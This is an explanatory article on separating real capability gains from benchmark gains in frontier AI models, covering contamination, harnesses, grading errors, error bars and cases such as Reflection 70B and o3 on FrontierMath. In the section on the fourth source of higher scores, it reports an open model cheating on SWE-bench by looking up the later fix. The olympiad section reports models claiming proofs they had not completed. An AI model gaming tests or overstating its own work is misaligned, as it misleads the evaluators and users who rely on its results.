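# How to tell real capability gains from benchmark gains in new AI models

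## What a release claims and why scores rise

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and replace them quickly. For example, Anthropic published its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and announced Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. Each release comes with test scores, most of them higher than those of the previous release, and buyers, researchers and governments interpret the increase as progress.

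The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, consists of 66 jobs that a model has to do from a computer's command line. Most readers care about capability, meaning what a model can do across a class of tasks, including tasks it has not been tested on, when someone sets it up properly and it tries. For Terminal-Bench, that class is command-line work in general. A higher score is evidence of greater capability, but other things can raise a score, and a release seldom contains enough information to tell what caused the increase.

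### What a laboratory publishes

The main document is usually a system card, a long account of the tests that a laboratory ran or commissioned before release. The summary table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 sets the new model beside its predecessor, another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are five of its fourteen rows, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
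|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 81.2 | 80 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 56 | 42 | 52 | 37 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 52.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 22.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 60.9 | 57.8 | 56.6 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 |

According to a note under the table, Anthropic ran the new model at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer, and averaged five trials. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the successor model at this setting costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task in the company's own suite. So the headline figure comes from a set-up that few people will use for an ordinary request.

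The comparison columns need as much care. Anthropic took its rivals' figures from their system cards or from public leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench, it ran its models inside Claude Code, its own coding program, while the leaderboard's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's program, Codex, so each column measures a model together with the software around it. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert advises treating comparisons between laboratories as directional at best, because each laboratory tunes prompts and formats to its own needs and rarely holds the amount of reasoning equal.

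Sometimes the scores being compared even cover different tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that the Fable score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had answered. A fallback model is a second, usually weaker model that answers when safeguards block the first.

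Release pages also list individual achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An open problem has no published solution, so a model can't have solved it by memorizing the answer, which can inflate ordinary benchmark scores. But the lab chooses which achievements to list, and the list doesn't show how often the model failed at similar tasks.

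### Five sources of a higher score

The first possible source of a higher score is greater ability, meaning the new model can do things that the old one could not. This is the explanation the laboratory has in mind.

The second is contamination, which means that test questions or answers, exact or reworded, were in the model's training data or can be looked up during the test. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose questions were either kept from the developer and out of public data or written after the model was trained. ArXivMath turns each month's new mathematics papers into problems, so a month's problems are held out for models whose training data ends before that month. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on the 49 problems from June 2026, and it scored 91.3% without tools. But the model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic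 says it did not check for overlap and cannot rule out contamination.

Looking up answers during the test is a separate risk. For the version of Humanity's Last Exam that allows web search, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, used another model to review every transcript, and marked answers wrong if the tested model had fetched them from such a source. A laboratory can also use a public benchmark as a target while developing a model, which is a milder form of exposure that no filter catches. Lambert points out that laboratories do not disclose which public benchmarks they used this way.

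The third source of higher scores is better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits during a test. Lambert gives an extreme example from a single game-like environment in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% there with no harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for that environment.

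BenchCAD, a benchmark of computer-aided design, shows how much the set-up can change the apparent size of an advance. A model sees pictures of a machine part and writes code to reproduce it, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two shapes overlap. Without tools, Fable 5 scored 0.376 and Fable 5.1 scored 0.437. With tools to run code and inspect the result, they scored 0.675 and 0.843, so the new model's lead was nearly three times as large. Comparing the old model without tools to the new model with them would show a rise from 0.376 to 0.843, most of it due to the tools. Users with the same tools will benefit from a gain from elicitation, but it is weak evidence that the model itself has improved.

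The fourth source is cheating or faulty grading. A model cheats when it scores by exploiting the test environment or using forbidden means instead of doing the task. Lambert reports that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in public software, one open model searched the project's stored history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts. Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, checks answers with hidden tests that often fit only one reference solution, and Anthropic found that these tests had failed some valid programs. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark. Fixing such faults can raise scores without any change in the model.

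Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth, and the official answer is oganesson, although scientists have made only a few atoms of it and expect it to be a solid. Because of such errors, Lambert puts the practical maximum on most benchmarks at 90 to 95%. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A better successor could barely improve on those scores. When benchmarks saturate, researchers write harder tests or turn to measures with no fixed maximum, such as scales that combine many benchmarks through item response theory and the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish.

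### How large a gap chance can produce

The fifth source is luck. A benchmark holds a limited number of questions, and another set of the same difficulty would have suited a given model slightly better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones, so that the score becomes an estimate of the skill behind it. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of that estimate is

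√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 80% on 500 tasks, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

When two models are tested independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The scores must then differ by about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

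That threshold drops when both models answer the same questions and the analyst compares them question by question. Most of the luck in the draw is then common to both: an unusually hard batch hurts both scores and leaves the difference alone. Miller writes the standard error of the paired difference as

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 tasks and a new one 420, a gap of 4 points. Taken as independent results, the difference has a margin of nearly 5 points either way, so it could be nothing. Now suppose the detailed results show that the new model solved 40 tasks the old one had failed, and failed 20 the old one had solved. Only those 60 tasks bear on the difference. Its standard error comes to 1.5 points, the margin to 3, and the 4-point gain stands clear of chance.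 The catch is that this takes the question-level results of both models, and a summary table has only totals.

Related questions make a score less precise than the number of questions suggests. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that solves one in French will probably solve it in German. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. He also calculates that a test needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times in five, even with the randomness of individual answers averaged away.

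Many current benchmarks have far fewer tasks, because each task can take a model hours. Laboratories try to compensate by running every task many times, but this helps less than one might expect. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on each of them ten times. If those 700 runs were independent questions, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points, and explains that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either almost always or almost never, so repeats add little information. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 it reports only 1.6 to 2 points, which is about what the formula gives if every repeat counts as a new question. That range probably understates how uncertain the score is as a measure of command-line work in general.

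Some differences in the table are too large for chance to explain. The 28-point rise on Terminal-Bench-Science is more than twice what chance could plausibly produce, and Fable 5.1's 14-point lead over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be too large even if the true errors were double the stated ones. Its 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 on the same test could be chance even at the stated errors. The 1.2 points on SWE-bench Pro roughly fit Lambert's rule of thumb that a gap of about one point between two press releases is noise. Some outside testers make such judgments easier by publishing margins of error. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) gives them for most scores, and the margin reaches 5.9 points on one benchmark.

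### What makes a gain durable

Ruling out chance leaves the other four sources of a higher score. A gain is a durable capability shift if it carries over to unseen tasks, survives a change of tester and set-up, is present in the released model and its successors, and shows up in practical use. A gain from exposure to the test questions doesn't carry over to unseen tasks. A gain that depends on one laboratory's harness or one faulty grader tends to shrink when somebody else runs the test.

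The third mark matters because the model that a laboratory tests is not always the one that customers get. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as Mythos 5.1, but it scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 while Mythos scored 60.9%. Several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A newer model can also score lower than its predecessor. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scores 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on a combined index of coding tests, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code.

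A gain can be real and still narrow. On the same outside test, the larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points above its predecessor on a broad index of ability but showed no improvement on the coding index. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks that a program can check automatically and quickly. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Early use of Fable 5.2, the general-access version, is also consistent with a narrow gain. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks but finds it not appreciably better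 than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones.

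## Release claims that failed checks, and doubts that were soon overtaken

Several famous launch scores shrank or disappeared when outsiders checked them. In the same period, some careful doubts about what models could do lasted only months. These cases are useful because people examined each one closely, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are. A well-known company's failed claim makes news, while a score that an outsider reproduces to within a point usually goes unreported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has systematically compared developers' scores with outside runs, but only on GPQA, a test of science questions, and only for what it describes as a curated subset of models.

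### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report placed the model "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Tech Brew (2024) recounts that a separate paper found GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every jurisdiction.

A percentile depends on which test-takers a score is compared with. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's score is near the 90th percentile in approximate conversions from February sittings of the Illinois exam. Many February candidates failed the previous July and score well below candidates in general. Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile against a July sitting, and estimated that it was at the 62nd among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar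 exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes his view that first-time takers are the fairest comparison, or successful candidates if the point is to compare the model with an actual lawyer.

The model still passed in this re-analysis, but its rank fell from the 90th percentile to the 48th solely because the re-analysis compared it with a different group of people. A laboratory could therefore report a jump in percentile for its next model by changing the comparison group again.

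### Reflection 70B

Outsiders could not reproduce the benchmark scores claimed for Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced the model on September 5, 2024 as the best open-source model in the world. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Shumer had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anybody could test them.

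Within days, Artificial Analysis found Reflection 70B significantly weaker than Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's free model of the same size, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, and the testers then got access to a private version running on someone else's servers. According to their account, which the Hugging Face user Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM*, the private version did impressively, though not as well as Shumer had first claimed, and they could not verify which model was producing the answers. A later public upload again gave significantly worse results.

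Shumer apologized five days after the announcement and later admitted that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024). Sahil Chaudhary founded the company that, according to Shumer, had generated training data for the model. He conceded that nobody had reproduced the scores he had passed on, and VentureBeat reports that he could not explain why the model sometimes identified itself as a variant of Anthropic's Claude.

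About a month later, Chaudhary published a post-mortem and said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. One critic quoted in VentureBeat pointed out that at least four of the figures differed from the first set, and another that a month was long enough to train a new model. The second objection is hard to answer after the fact, because a rerun supports the original claim only if it uses the original weights, and outsiders had no way to establish which weights those were.

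### o3 and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A program can check each answer, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI reported at launch that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a score of 25.2%. Because the problems were unpublished, the result looked safe from contamination.

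OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and The Decoder reports that this became public only on the day o3 was announced. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and could see the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch was arranging to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it.

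In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. Crouse's *OpenAI’s o3* (2025) notes that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December, and that the number of problems in the benchmark had changed since then. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which discusses another test, reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was a different model with less computing power available.

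The gap was already visible in OpenAI's own announcements. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, observed that those for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch could not tell how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores. Glazer thought it might have used some mixture of extreme computing budgets, tools and majority votes among many answers, and he was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% with a programming tool and Epoch measured 11%. The higher scores may well describe something OpenAI's models could do under the right conditions, but they did not describe what a customer could buy.

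A later result for a different model bears on whether access to the problems also helped o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has 48 especially hard problems, of which OpenAI could see 28 and Epoch held back 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of the 20 hidden ones. It thus solved a quarter of the hidden problems and about a tenth of the visible ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. Eight problems are too few to prove much, and the result doesn't rule out that access helped o3, but it makes memorized solutions a less likely explanation for OpenAI's progress on the test.

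It is still sometimes unclear which model a launch figure describes. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. At 2:23 p.m. the page gave the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it gave 2%, and four other measures had changed too. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures gave its best estimate of "available model performance".

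### Llama 4 and the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, computes a score for each AI model from many such votes. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model would beat the other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

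When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted an Arena result from a different version than the one available to developers, as it later admitted. Using votes sampled between January and March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta variants on the Arena's main leaderboard before Llama 4's release, and 16 more on its image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and academic laboratories had none. The Arena allowed these companies to keep the results private and publish only the variant they preferred. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

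Choosing the best of many variants raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it lands somewhat above or below the true level. Suppose every variant's true level is 1200, and each test gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A company that tests one variant will get 1200 on average. If it tests two and keeps the better result, it gets 1210 unless both are low, which happens one time in four, so its average is 1205. With five variants, the average is above 1209.

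Real errors are closer to a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so the gain keeps growing as a company tests more variants. The expected best score among N equally good variants is

true score + c × standard error

where c is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. For one of the models that Singh and colleagues entered, the margin of error was about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of roughly 10. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high.

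They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. These gaps are within the margins of error, so a company that is allowed to discard the lower score can publish a score raised by chance.

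When variants differ, selection also finds the one that Arena voters prefer. Unlike the part due to luck, this part of the gain would survive a fresh round of voting, but it may not carry over to anything else. In a training experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from none to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Their estimate of the total benefit from private testing is less firm, because they put the gain in simulations at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. They mainly propose that the Arena publish every score a company obtains, which would at least let readers see how many variants the company tried.

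### Olympiad proofs

The surprise over o3's mathematics score also raised the question of what the score implied about mathematical ability in general. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reports that Glazer at first expected a model scoring 25% on FrontierMath to win IMO gold easily. When o3-mini came out with a similar score, the essayist could not get it to solve a single recent olympiad problem. Longer reasoning might have helped, but the essayist suspected that the main cause was the kind of question FrontierMath asks. Each answer is a number or another short expression, which a model can often reach without the ideas that a proof requires.

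Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested proofs directly. They took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, too soon for any existing model to have trained on them, and had each model write four full solutions to every problem. Four judges with olympiad experience did the marking. Two of them marked each problem independently, out of seven points, so a perfect paper earned 42. All six models in the first round got less than 5% of the points. Models that the team added later did better, up to 30%. The researchers also had AI models grade the same solutions, and o3-mini's marks were nothing like the judges':

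| Model | Judges' score (of 42) | o3-mini's score (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They skipped crucial steps, calling them trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and claimed it held in general. Generalizing this way does no harm when only the final number is graded. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were far from reasoning rigorously at olympiad level and that existing training methods might not be enough to get them there.

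Four months later, in July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. Each had a single submission, and the proofs contained no logical gaps.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists intermediate steps that make the contrast less abrupt than it looks. In May, Google had announced that an enhanced version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of the harder problems from the same American olympiad. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one IMO problem and came close on two others when testers let it write 32 solutions per attempt and choose the best by judging them in a knockout tournament, then kept the best of four attempts. A UCLA professor reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the full gold-medal performance with only a harness added. The essay's author had written in March that o3-mini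 seemed to have much of the raw material for these problems and that small improvements might be enough.

He also thought the medal showed an advance in reliability, since the models now produced complete proofs on their only try, but little new ability. On the coach Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25. The sixth was a 50, and no model got even its answer right. In 2024, Google's specialized system AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40.

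The scores in *Proof or Bluff?* were sound, and they exposed a weakness that tests with short answers had hidden. But they measured particular models in one set-up, and it was a mistake to conclude that the methods behind those models had reached a limit. Reading 25% on FrontierMath as the ability to win an olympiad is the same mistake in the opposite direction.

### FrontierMath after o3

FrontierMath went through the same reversal. In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, at 6.3%. Most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored 0% there, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*.

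Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimates how many problems in Tiers 1–3, the larger and easier part of the benchmark, the models of the day could solve with unlimited tries. A single run of GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems and 32 runs together solved 46%, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Across all the runs of all the models Epoch had on file, 165 of 290 problems (57%) were solved at least once. Epoch extrapolated from there to a ceiling of 70%, allowing for errors in 10% of the problems and taking the remaining 20% to be out of reach.

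That ceiling applied only to the models of October 2025, and Epoch AI expected newer ones to score 70% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI put the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

But those scores come from a revised test. An audit had found small but critical errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Every model scored higher on the new version, and their ranking stayed much the same. Epoch had previously allowed for only about a quarter as many errors, so some of the problems it had counted as out of reach probably contained errors.

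In October, Epoch suggested that future gains would show greater reliability if they came from problems some model had already solved at least once, and greater capability if they came from problems no model had solved. The corrections make this test unreliable for Tiers 1–3. The audit left 172 of those problems unchanged, only slightly more than the 165 that models had solved by October, so the increase in the totals could come from a mixture of greater reliability and corrected questions. Separating the two would require results for each problem, or a comparison of old and new models on the corrected set.

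The Tier 4 totals are enough to show that the audit's changes don't explain the whole gain. The audit left 31 of the 43 problems unchanged, and Fable 5 failed only about five of the 43. Even if all its failures were among the unchanged problems, it solved at least two dozen that had been sound all along. A year earlier, o4-mini had solved three in the entire set.

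## Experiments that leak test questions into training

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether access to FrontierMath problems raised o3's score, because there is no version of o3 without that access to compare it with. Researchers who train their own models can make such a comparison by putting test questions into one model's training data, keeping them out of another's, and testing both. Most of these models are small, but the experiments show which kinds of exposure raise a score and which checks would detect that exposure.

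### How questions reach the training data

A language model learns first from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then from smaller sets of chosen examples (post-training). Test questions can enter at either stage. The simplest way is for the training data to include a copy of the benchmark. Benchmark authors publish their questions on sites such as Hugging Face, and other people re-upload them. Authors often include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the file and exclude it from training. But Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of two benchmarks from which the uploaders had removed the marker.

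*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 346 problems long enough for the search, 183 had passages that appeared in the data, mostly in collections of mathematical text rather than general web pages.

Copies of test questions get into post-training data too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The Olmo team had reported Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score, and has since fixed the error.

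Test questions can also enter training data as semantic duplicates, which are texts with the same content in different words. Forums discuss exam questions, textbooks word the same exercise differently, and developers use AI models to rewrite existing material into new training examples.

### Why filters miss rewordings

Developers usually look for leaked questions by matching strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 checked for runs of 13 words that a training text shared with a test question, and its filter for GPT-4 checked for 50 shared characters. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes a question that asks for a function to flatten a nested list (turn lists within lists into one list). Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does this with different variable names and a different method. A model that learns this function can answer the test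 question, but string matching misses the function because it shares no long run of words with the question.

They ran several developers' filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. These are the shares that each filter removed, in per cent:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
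| Olmo 3 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9 | 0.6 |

The Olmo team had already filtered part of this data, so the filters would probably do better on raw text. Looser matching can remove texts that contain no leaked questions. Anand counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training data, and a filter that flagged seven shared words would remove all those texts along with any real leaks.

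### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They processed all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether any was a duplicate. They defined duplicates broadly, counting any text that poses the same task, poses a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key idea.

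The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. False alarms can inflate these figures, because a single one is enough to count a question as duplicated. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, checking 100 pairs per question would produce a false duplicate for 63% of questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge's false-alarm rate was as high as 5.5%, and they had a stronger model recheck what it flagged. The MBPP result holds anyway, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, and it could also be too low, because the researchers searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

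It is also debatable whether MBPP's duplicates count as contamination, because any programming course teaches exercises like these, and a model could hardly learn to program from data that contained none of them.

### Gains on questions that did not leak

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on duplicates changes benchmark scores. They randomly split each of three benchmarks in half and trained a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters (weights) on duplicates of one half. Some runs used exact copies, and others used semantic duplicates they had generated. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, it shows results for the kind that raised accuracy most on the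 leaked half.

| Benchmark | Training | Leaked half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
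| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR rows matter most for anyone reading a release because they show that comparing public and secret scores can miss a leak. Suppose a laboratory had trained on duplicates of a benchmark's public half while an independent tester kept the other half secret. The tester would measure 87.5% on the public questions and 87.9% on the secret ones and conclude that nothing had leaked, even though the leak had raised both scores by more than 20 points.

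Comparing scores on public and hidden questions exposes memorized answers, because a memorized answer helps only with its own question. The comparison can't expose a skill that works across the whole benchmark and nowhere else. GPT-5 Pro's success on the hidden problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 therefore rules out recitation, but practice on the visible problems could still have helped the model solve them.

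Spiesberger and colleagues call this kind of gain shallow generalization, meaning that it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard for the model is unlikely to show a modest improvement. For ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, they used science questions. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by nearly 12 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP itself, so the model seems to have become somewhat better at programming.

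The effect also varies considerably. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Many of the benchmark's "unseen" puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's earlier training. Some of the gain on MuSR may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, since the gain grew when a better model wrote the worked solutions. Similarity of topic is not enough to produce the effect, since training on the most similar non-duplicate texts left scores on MuSR and MBPP within 3 points of where they started.

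In ordinary training, duplicates are mixed with much other material. To imitate this, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with one trained only on ordinary examples. On the unseen questions, the model trained on duplicates scored 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

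For Olmo 3, more than half of that lead arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The Qwen results don't have this problem, and the lead was already clear after five passes. The rate of duplicates is more open to question. Four per 10,000 examples is the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP, whose exercises are widespread. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, and a new or difficult benchmark is likely to have far fewer than MBPP.

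### Copies in pretraining

Other models learned only the answers to leaked questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems with solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Those trained on ten copies or fewer scored about the same as models trained on none, but scores jumped at around 100 copies.

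A hundred copies is a lot for models of this size. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and close to a fifth of the smallest's.

The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Even heavily contaminated models solved practically none of either version. This looks like the opposite of the MuSR result, most likely because the models started with different levels of skill. The clean models in this experiment also solved practically nothing, and a model with no mathematical skill can use a leaked solution only by reciting it. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the MuSR questions, so it had existing skill to build on. The two experiments also used different benchmarks and leaked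 the questions at different stages of training, which could also contribute to the difference.

Exposure had a measurable effect long before it produced right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss on the official solutions, that is, how badly it predicts them token by token, and fitted the formula

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

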